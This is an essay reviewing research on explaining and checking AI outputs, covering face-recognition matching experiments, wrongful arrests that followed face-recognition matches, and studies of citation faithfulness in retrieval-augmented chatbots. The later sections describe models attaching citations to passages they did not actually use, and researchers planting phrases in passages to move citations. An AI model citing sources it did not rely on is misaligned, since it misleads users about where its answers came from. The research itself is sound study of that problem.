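In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that a medical AI system's accuracy matters more than whether people understand it. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. According to *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023), London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", unless there is assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

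Ratti and Zuchowski describe a Swedish trial that tested an AI system in much the same way as a drug. Researchers randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with the help of AI. Early results from about 80,000 women showed similar rates of cancer detection in both groups and less work for radiologists with AI. In the full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The researchers did not need to explain how the network read a mammogram to obtain these figures.

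Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this idea into a theory of justified belief called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a system's output if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. As evidence of reliability, they accept comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether results depend on quirks of the model, the system's record of successes and failures, and expert judgement. They add that explanations from a second, simpler model cannot replace this evidence, because somebody would have to show that the second model describes the first one correctly.

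If this is right, an officer could be justified in believing a match without seeing the photographs, so the argument does not favour input displays in particular. But it does undermine one reason for wanting an explanation, that nobody should believe an output without one.

Durán (2025) has since made clear that a good score is not enough. *Beyond transparency* discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It was right about 95% of the time, but Durán argues that this does not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because facial traits alone are no basis for such a belief. An input display would help here, because a user who learns that the network received only a photograph of a face knows that the input contained no evidence of any crime, and can object without knowing how the network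 works.

Critics of reliabilism also ask where and for whom a system is reliable. Hatherley points out that a system might be more reliable than doctors across a whole population but less reliable in a particular town, for a protected group or for patients with a certain disease. There may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison, so the advice to trust whichever is more reliable does not always give an answer. London's defenders could reasonably reply that this calls for more detailed tests, and for new tests after each update, but that is little help to a doctor who has to decide before anyone has run them.

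Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard object that accuracy does not guarantee better health, since the effect on patients also depends on how doctors respond to a system. They think a less accurate system might do more good if doctors understood it better. The Swedish trial illustrates the gap between accuracy and outcomes. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, a sign of what screening had missed, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

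More testing would not answer every objection. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that recommends a course of chemotherapy. Its recommendation may depend on how it weighs pain against a longer life, which neither the doctor nor the patient can see. A trial can measure pain and survival, but it cannot determine how much pain a particular patient should accept for a longer life.

Durán and Jongsma, two leading defenders of opaque systems, largely accept this, since they distinguish a justified belief from a justified action. In their example, a reliable system finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the system, and both are acting cautiously. In a later reply to critics, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they say that doctors should "as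 a minimum" be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the input data and its quality.

### Explanations that make answers checkable

People can use test results to decide whether to rely on a system in general, but if they always follow whichever is more accurate overall, the system or their own judgment, they will never do better than that one alone. Fok and Weld are interested in complementary performance, where a person and a system together do better than either would alone. To achieve it, people have to notice when the system is wrong in a particular case. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide when to rely on the system only to the extent that they let people verify its answer.

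The main example is a maze. A system reports that there is a way through, and the user would normally have to solve the maze to check this. If the system also draws the path, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Checkable answers can help even when the system is usually wrong. Suppose a person classifies 80% of images correctly, and the system is right only 10% of the time, but the person can tell exactly which of its answers are right. If the person accepts those answers and classifies the rest alone with the same 80% accuracy, their overall accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

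A user who checks the evidence may be able to confirm an answer but not rule it out. If the path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, the user knows that this path is wrong, but there may be another way out. How much the evidence helps also depends on the question. If the system has to find which of three exits is closest, drawing the path to one exit hardly helps. Fok and Weld expect that users would need to see the shortest path to each of the three exits.

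Explanations that describe how a model decided often fail this test. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. A system wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may be faithful, but a user who reads only those words will agree with the mistake. If the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check the answer. Fok and Weld therefore consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. They accept that faithful explanations may be more useful for finding faults in a model or predicting whether it will work elsewhere.

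By this standard, two photographs could help an officer more than an accurate saliency map would. This is probably the best argument for input displays, but it is an argument that they are useful. Fok and Weld do not suggest that evidence for an answer reveals how the system reached it. Face matching is also only partly like the maze. After a search through a million pictures, comparing one pair saves the user a huge amount of work. But if the system reports that nobody in the database matches, the user has no pair to compare. And if there was only one pair from the start, such as a traveller and a passport, the user has to do the whole task again.

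Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where they judged that the explanations allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people did equally well with just the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, after the results were published. Five successes is also a small number, and several came from tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as mazes and trivia questions.

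Newer experiments on checking text have mostly had similar results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people rated whether AI-generated sentences were true. Search results and snippets of evidence did not lead to overreliance, but adding the AI's verdict and its confidence did. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), both retrieved passages and AI-written explanations helped people check answers faster without reducing their overall accuracy, but those who saw the AI-written explanations were worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. However, in the fact-checking research in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were no more likely to accept wrong verdicts with explanations that quoted the relevant evidence than with no explanation.

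These results suggest a problem with the usual face-matching display, which shows the photographs and the system's verdict together. Users can check the match by looking at the photographs, but the verdict may persuade them before they have looked properly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar effect on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the AI got right, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76 it got wrong. Asking users to record their own judgement before they see the verdict might reduce its influence, though it would take longer.

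*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring verifiability directly, by scoring how well a justification helps people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. This differs from simulatability, because a user might predict a model's answer without knowing whether it is right. Raising the score required outside information suited to the subject. For a face match, that might be a third photograph of the wanted person.

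General conclusions about what helps users spot mistakes are still hard to draw. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people accept correct AI advice and reject incorrect advice. The interventions tested helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so they are a poor guide to how trained staff would perform when checking a match.

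## How well do people check image pairs that a system has matched?

People often make mistakes when they compare photographs of strangers, even when no system has suggested an answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports a usual error rate of 10% to 20% under ideal conditions, including among professionals. People do worse when the pictures are old or of poor quality, when they are short of time, or when the face belongs to someone of another race. London's Heathrow Airport handled more than 235,000 international passengers a day in July 2023, so even a 2% error rate there would mean more than 4,700 mistakes a day.

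These error rates come from pairs that researchers put together. The lookalikes that a database search returns are harder to judge. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on the results of a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants looked for a person among the candidates the system returned, and were wrong more than half the time for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specially trained facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points. Face recognition software has improved a lot since then, but better software also finds closer lookalikes, so the human part of the task has probably not become easier.

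### When the verdict is on the screen

Kokje and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments, meaning they published their plans before collecting data. Participants saw two faces, usually with an AI system's verdict of "match" or "mismatch", and decided whether the faces belonged to the same person. The faces came from 200 pairs of photographs of men, cropped to show only the head. The verdicts came from Facenet, a 2015 network that was right about 92.9% of the pairs. The best current systems are more accurate, so participants had more mistakes to catch than a border officer with modern software would.

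The first experiment, with 94 people and 192 pairs, varied what participants believed about the system's accuracy. In one block of pairs, they saw no verdict from the system. In the other three, they saw its verdicts, and the researchers told them its accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown. The system was the same each time. Compared with no verdict, verdicts from the system of "unknown" accuracy raised the odds of a correct answer by 36%, and those from the "95%" system raised them by 34%. The 19% increase for the "70%" system was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

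As a group, participants with advice still did no better than the system alone, but individuals varied a lot. Thirty of the 94 beat the system's accuracy without seeing any verdicts, and 40 did so when they saw verdicts of unknown accuracy.

Participants did 19.3% better when the software's verdict was right than when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they also did worse than their average without advice. The advice may not explain the whole gap, since pairs that the software gets wrong may also be hard for people.

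In the second experiment, with 78 people, the two faces belonged to different people in 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs in a block. At a real border, nearly everyone carries their own passport, so an officer rarely sees a mismatch. The mismatch rate had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but participants leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare. The 5% block contained only two mismatched pairs, so one unusually difficult pair could have changed its results considerably.

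In the third experiment, 75 people saw a similarity score, shown as a percentage, next to half of the verdicts. The score raised accuracy by only 1.13%, and it helped only when the verdict was right. It also made participants more certain of their answers. They did 29.2% worse when the verdict was wrong than when it was right. The system's mistakes tended to have scores close to the threshold, so a score just above it was a reason to look again, but participants do not seem to have used it that way.

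### Judging before seeing the verdict

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three more preregistered experiments to test whether people would catch more of the system's mistakes if they had to look at the faces first. The system judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly, and the best 10% of participants received a bonus.

In the first of these experiments, 80 people could press a key to see the system's verdict, and did so for 26.5% of the pairs. They tended to follow the verdicts they asked for, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they did not ask, they did better on the pairs that the system got wrong and worse on the pairs it got right. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when the verdict was always visible.

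Next, 77 people always saw the verdict but saw the similarity score only if they asked for it. They asked more often when the verdict was wrong (19.9% of the time) than when it was right (12.0%), so they had some sense of when to be suspicious. They were also less likely to follow the verdict after asking for the score. But most verdicts were right, so following them less often lowered people's accuracy overall.

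The last experiment had 86 participants and 120 pairs. In one block, people gave their own answer first and saw the verdict only if it disagreed with them, after which they could change their answer. In another block, the verdict appeared together with the faces. From the published breakdown of answers, one can work out how often people were right:

| | Own first answer | Verdict shown with the faces | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
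|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs the system got right | 89.4% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Pairs the system got wrong | 74.4% | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| All pairs | 88.3% | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Showing the system's verdict only when participants disagreed with it gave the highest overall accuracy, slightly above the system's own 92.5%, but the difference from showing it straight away was not statistically significant. On the pairs the system got wrong, this approach gave the lowest accuracy. In 25.6% of these cases, participants made the same mistake as the system, so they never got a second look. In another 12%, they were right at first but changed their answer after seeing the wrong verdict.

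People were fairly good at resisting wrong verdicts once they had given their own answer. When they were right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer 83.9% of the time. But they also kept it 40.8% of the time when they were wrong and the system was right. Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delaying the verdict or showing it selectively can reduce overreliance, but may also lead people to disregard more correct advice. They suggest that the extra scepticism may be worth this drawback at passport control, where a mistake can do great harm. If the system is far more accurate than people, however, rejecting its correct verdicts becomes the bigger problem.

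The table also helps separate the effect of wrong verdicts from the difficulty of the pairs. On pairs that the system got wrong, people were right 74.4% of the time before seeing any verdict and 71.7% with the wrong verdict beside the faces, a difference of only about seven answers out of 258. People often went along with wrong verdicts, but it seems they would have made many of the same mistakes alone. This comparison rests on just nine pairs of faces, so other pairs could give a different result.

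If people and software tend to make the same mistakes, an officer's agreement with a match is weaker confirmation than it seems. Participants' first answers were wrong for 11.7% of the pairs, and the system was wrong for 7.5%. If these mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong for about 0.9% of the pairs (0.117 × 0.075), but both were wrong for 1.9%.

### Matching hotel rooms

A similarity score gives the user very little to check, so a heatmap showing which parts of the pictures affected the score might be more useful. *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested this with TraffickCam, a search engine that helps investigators of human trafficking identify hotel rooms in photographs. TraffickCam ranks pictures from a large database by their similarity to the investigator's picture,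 and the investigator then has to decide which ones show the same hotel.

All participants searched for the same four rooms, two easy and two hard. The researchers randomly chose which participants could also open a heatmap for each pair. Participants submitted a ranked list of hotels and scored 1 if the right hotel came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 if it was missing.

| | Without heatmaps (26 people) | With heatmaps (19 people) |
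|---|---|---|
| Easy searches: average score | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Hard searches: average score | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Easy searches: confidence from 1 to 5 | 4.29 | 4.36 |
| Hard searches: confidence from 1 to 5 | 3.28 | 3.03 |

The heatmaps had no significant effect on accuracy, confidence or time taken, but with only 45 people in the analysis, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers left out nine of the 54 people they recruited, including seven who had access to the heatmaps but never opened one. Leaving out those seven makes the comparison less reliable, because people who choose to open heatmaps may differ from people who do not.

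Participants who already had a good idea of how image search works did better on the hard searches than other participants. Within this group, those with heatmaps were less confident than those without, but no less accurate. People who had used heatmaps were also more likely to mention afterwards that the system computes a similarity score, so they may have learned something about how the system works in general, though this did not measurably help them find the right hotel.

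A user can have a good reason to accept a match without learning why the system made it. In one example from Wazzan and colleagues, two photographs showed rooms in the same hotel, and the heatmap marked the headboard and the lamps. The rooms also had similar artwork. The system had not relied on the artwork, but a user who noticed it would have further evidence that the match was right.

That user's check would be sound with or without the heatmap. But a user who saw only the two photographs might assume that the system had noticed the artwork too, and expect it to fail if the hotel replaced its pictures, although a new headboard would be more likely to cause a problem.

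In a second example, the rooms belonged to different hotels. The heatmap marked the decorative bed scarves, which looked alike at first but had different stripes. The lamps also differed, but they were outside the marked region. The heatmap showed the user where to look more closely, but the user still had to notice that the stripes were different.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

Participants in these experiments could lose at most a bonus. In July 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank fraud in and around Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that the case began when police in neighbouring West Fargo used Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of photographs collected from the internet. It returned Lipps as a possible suspect, and West Fargo police shared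 the result with Fargo police.

A Fargo detective checked the result by comparing surveillance video of a woman withdrawing money with Lipps's driver's licence photograph and social media accounts, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that the detective wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. Nobody from the Fargo police contacted Lipps before the arrest.

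The software had made a different comparison, because West Fargo police had searched with the photograph on a fake ID. Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, admitted that his detectives had wrongly assumed the search also included the surveillance photographs. He also pointed out, in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), that the person using a fake ID might not be the person pictured on it. Even a correct match would therefore have identified only the person pictured. A display of every image used in the search could have prevented the detectives' mistake, but it would not have explained how Clearview compares faces.

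The detective also could not tell from the comparison where Lipps had been. Her lawyer later found bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She spent more than five months in jail before the charges were dismissed and she was released on Christmas Eve.

The detective may also have missed visible differences. A&E, a television network, reports that Lipps's legal complaint describes differences in build, facial features and tattoos between her and the woman in the video. No court has ruled on this claim. Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Lipps sued the city and the detective in September 2026. The city has since asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

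The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident, for crimes in Maryland. Maryland detectives relied on a face recognition result and their own impression that she looked like the suspect. They did not check whether she could have been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma.

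Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. A federal judge has allowed his lawsuit against the detective to go ahead (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

Asking a witness to confirm the match may not help either. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues this in a lawsuit on behalf of Robert Dillon, whom police arrested on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. The software had listed Dillon as a possible match for a man in grainy surveillance footage, and a witness then picked him out of a set of photographs.

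The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) explains why such a choice is weak evidence. When the software selects an innocent person because they look like the culprit, police then add photographs of other people who look like that person, and these usually resemble the culprit less. A witness who looks for the closest likeness will therefore tend to pick the software's candidate, which repeats the software's mistake but looks like independent confirmation.

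According to the complaint, 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States followed incorrect face recognition results, and more than half involved a photo line-up of this kind. The complaint presents one side of a dispute, but the argument about line-ups does not depend on what happened to Dillon. These cases show how a check can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because nobody has counted the false matches that detectives noticed and threw out.

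### Designing the check

The experiments give some support to asking people for their own judgement before they see the system's verdict. Telling them to ignore the verdict is less promising. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which researchers told participants to disregard the system, but participants still gave more correct answers when it was right. The police in Dillon's case had a written policy that face recognition results were only investigative leads and that officers must make their own identification. Officers may find that hard once they have seen the result.

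Another advantage of judging first is that software can combine the person's opinion with its own score. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Phillips and others in which combining one facial examiner's judgements with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy on the test. Neither judgement influenced the other, whereas the algorithm's verdict could influence an examiner who was asked to accept or reject it.

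When the person and the system agree, they may still be making the same mistake. Different evidence, such as the bank records in Lipps's case, is then likely to help more than looking at the images again. Kokje and colleagues also suggest having people decide only the cases where the system is uncertain. That could save work, but a close lookalike may have a high score, so a designer would first have to measure how many false matches people would no longer see.

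Showing several candidates could remind users that many people look alike. At most one candidate can be the suspect, and if the suspect is not in the database, none of them is. Extra pictures helped people judge the bird identifications described earlier. But participants in the 2015 passport study saw several candidates and made mistakes more than half the time, perhaps because a longer list gives people more chances to find a convincing lookalike. Showing some people one candidate and others several from the same searches could help determine whether extra candidates reduce mistakes.

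The case for using trained examiners is stronger, but only if their training is as specialised as that of the examiners in the passport study. The ACLU complaint puts professional examiners' average error rate at about 30% on simulated face recognition searches.

Zibolski said that his Fargo police detectives should have sent the surveillance photographs to a state intelligence centre whose staff are trained in facial recognition. The police did so only after Lipps's release, and the centre suggested other possible suspects.

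## What do cited sources and training text reveal about a language model's answer?

The Fargo detectives were wrong about which pictures the face recognition software had used in its search. Chatbot users can make a similar mistake, because the information in a sentence may not have come from the source listed beside it.

Many chatbots that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation. A program first searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the user's question. The system then numbers the best passages, adds them to the model's input and tells the model to cite a passage by number after each statement. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), the model received five passages of about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

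A citation links one passage to one sentence, and many readers will assume that the sentence came from that passage. The citation is unfaithful if the model wrote the sentence without relying on that passage. A bare list of the five passages could not be unfaithful in this way, because it would imply nothing about how the model used them.

### Support and use

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. For the citation to be faithful, the system must also have retrieved the document, and the document must have had a causal effect on the statement.

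In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. If the model took the answer from the document, the citation is correct and faithful. But the model may have learned the answer in training and then attached a document that agreed with it, which they call post-rationalisation. The citation is then correct but unfaithful, although the user sees the same text. Citations are unfaithful by design in some systems, which write the answer first and search for sources afterwards.

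Someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany can read the cited document and ignore how the model found the answer. Whether the model used the document matters more to a hospital that replaces an outdated drug guideline in the collection its chatbot searches and expects the chatbot's answers to change. If the model has been answering from memory, they may stay the same.

A cited source may also fail to support the answer. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) mentions a 2023 study by Nelson Liu and others in which citations fully supported only about half the sentences from AI search engines. Readers can detect this problem, unlike post-rationalisation, by checking the source.

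### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from sources. After the model answered a question, they took a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage that contained no facts supporting the answer. Then they asked the question again.

The model cited the altered passage for the phrase in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, and in 57% when it was one the model had identified as relevant but not cited. The paper's summary says up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the researchers had planted a phrase in every case to attract the citation, so this is not the rate in ordinary use. The percentages also leave out the 30% to 37% of new answers in which the researchers could not find the original phrase.

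Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and counted those answers too. They also worked out how often the model would have cited the altered passage without the planted words. In the main version of the test, this rate was zero because they used only passages that the model had not cited for that sentence. With the planted words, the model cited the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles and for 2.9% on a set about other web pages.

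In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still among the passages.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that developers had trained further with rewards for correct answers. None was measurably less affected by the planted words than the original. The study would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points but could have missed a smaller one.

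These experiments show that a few matching words can be enough to change which passage the model cites, but not where the answer came from, since the model may have read Ledger's name in the article both times. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the planted words are in the altered passage, so citing that passage could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside a model with 8 billion parameters for what causes it to add a citation. They ran it once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed how likely the model was to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name, here "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal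 representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected.

Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing by 20% made it add more than 90% of the citations it had left out, and its answers hardly changed. This suggests that answering and citing can be partly separate processes. However, most of the work used short questions with a single document, so it is better evidence of whether the model cites than of how it chooses between sources.

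### Changing the facts in the passages

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly whether answers came from the passages. They replaced a date or number in all the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the model the same question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if it gave the false value and from memory if it repeated the original. After one such change, a model dated the first iPhone to 1967. When the passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the same model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages.

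Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the researchers could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. A program that checks whether passages support a sentence did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

The result depends on how believable the false date is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, but 16.3% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the test partly measures how strongly a model resists bad information. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, often repeated the false date but warned that it looked wrong. Among the five Qwen models, larger ones tended to answer from memory more often, but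 the researchers did not test the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

A model can also have an answer in memory without using it. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value for 220 of the claims without any passages, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. In ordinary use, the passages and the model's memory usually agree and both may contribute to the answer, in which case there may be no single source to cite.

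### Removing passages

Researchers can also remove parts of the documents, much as RISE hides parts of a picture. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete a random selection of sentences and calculate how likely the model would be to give its original answer from the rest. After at least 32 rounds, their method fits this formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

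Here p is the probability of the original answer, b is a constant, and v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it was missing. The weight w₁ estimates how much that sentence raised the chance of the answer. The method sets many weights to zero, because only a few sentences usually matter. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 rounds were enough to pick out two main sentences from 98.

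Deleting several sentences at once helps when the documents contain repeated information. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the probability of the answer is 0.9 if at least one of them is present but 0.2 if both are missing. Deleting one at a time would change nothing, so both would seem irrelevant. With random deletions, some rounds remove both sentences, and the left side of the formula falls from 2.20 to −1.39. If all four combinations are equally common, an ordinary fit gives each sentence a weight of about 1.79, half the size of that drop.

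Removal tests can also find a passage that the model misread. If a model misreads a sentence and answers incorrectly, a search for supporting evidence may find nothing, but removing that sentence should make the wrong answer less likely. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on documents containing hidden malicious instructions, it ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

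The method is much worse at recognising answers that come from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues tested how well it separated these from answers that came from the passages, using Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 0.507, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that knows a fact may give the same answer without the passage, even if it relied on the passage when it had one.

A better method compared the model's predictions at the disputed date or number with and without all the passages. It scored 0.79 on average across the six models. But at best, 45% of the citations it flagged were for answers from memory, so users would spend much of their time checking sound citations.

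### Do people read the sources?

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use an AI system's documents when they check facts. (This is the fact-checking research in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* mentioned earlier.) Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model had used two documents to judge each claim true or false. Participants saw its verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open both documents on the same screen.

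The researchers divided participants into three groups. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The AI was wrong about half the claims.

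| | Explanation of uncertainty | Explanation of verdict | No explanation | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% | 35.7% |
| Named the documents as a basis for the decision | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% | 64% |

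The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the prediction. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else, including the explanation (51.8%), the verdict (41.1%) and their own knowledge (20.3%). Only three people never opened a document. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to rely on the documents less.

People could clearly tell good predictions from bad ones to some extent, and the documents may well be the reason. But every group could open the documents, so the study did not isolate their effect. Isolating it would take another group that saw the verdicts without the documents. Choosing to do more research when the AI was right was not always a mistake, since a careful person might want further evidence.

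Warren and colleagues had first tried the task on a few people, who thought aloud as they decided, with no time limit, whether each claim was true or false. After three sessions, the researchers noticed that people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdicts and explanations. They therefore added a time limit and asked participants whether to use the AI's prediction. The early sessions suggest that the documents let people judge the claims without understanding the AI.

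In the main study, one participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Comparing an explanation with the documents can show that it misrepresents them. But the model generated these explanations from prompts, and the researchers edited some of them. The study did not test whether the explanations described how the model had reached its verdict, so a mistake in an explanation was not necessarily a mistake in the process behind the verdict.

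Participants also couldn't see who had published the documents. Some tried to guess the documents' reliability from their writing style or use of statistics, and several found it hard to trust evidence without a named source.

People open sources much less often when they have to follow a link. In a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others, which Warren and colleagues cite, participants clicked on at least one source 22% to 28% of the time. In a 2024 study by Kim and others, the rate was about 7%, even though the questions were about health. Warren's participants only had to click on a box beside the claim, and the task may have seemed more serious to them. They were also paid to evaluate an AI system, so people at home might open fewer documents.

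In Kim's 2025 study, adding sources to answers reduced overreliance, although few people clicked on the sources. Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources' credibility may have mattered more than their contents. Kim's team had chosen good sources, but a chatbot could put a respectable name next to a false statement, and most users would not click the link to check.

### Text from the training data

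When a model answers from memory, the closest thing to a source is the text it learned from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches the training text of OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. For one of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps at most one for every 20 tokens, favouring long and unusual ones. It then retrieves up to ten training documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. If the model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user can open a training document that contains the same words and often find the web page it came from.

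Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat these documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. One reason is that a common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, of which OLMoTrace shows a random ten. Deleting any one of them from the training data would probably not change the answer. OLMoTrace also searches after the model has finished writing, much as a twin-system does when it looks for similar houses.

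A model can also produce text that matches its training data without copying it. OLMo solved a problem from a mathematics competition and correctly calculated that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The same line of working appeared in its training data, so the model may have memorised it, but a model that had learned the general method would have written the same line.

Text can also have a source even when a search finds no match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than another method at finding the original, because every new name interrupts the match.

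Influence functions are an attempt to measure causes instead. They estimate how a model's output would change if developers removed one example from the training data and trained the model again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in simpler notation is:

influence = g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(example)

Each g is a list of numbers describing how small changes to the model's parameters would affect its error on that text. H describes how the slope of the average training error changes as the parameters change. The simplest version leaves H out, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds the results. If a model had only two parameters, with g = (2, 1) for the answer and (1, 3) for a training example, the influence would be 2 + 3 = 5. For another example with g = (1, −2), it would be 2 − 2 = 0. A positive influence means that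 removing the example should make the answer less likely.

The formula assumes that training has minimized the error and that any small change to the model would raise it. Developers usually stop training large models before that point. H is also too big to calculate for such models, so researchers approximate it.

Checking the estimates by removing examples and retraining the model takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for 50 training examples with a small language model. The experiment trained one model on all the data and 50 more models, each with a different one of the 50 examples missing. Because training varies randomly from run to run, the experiment was repeated 50 times, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs.

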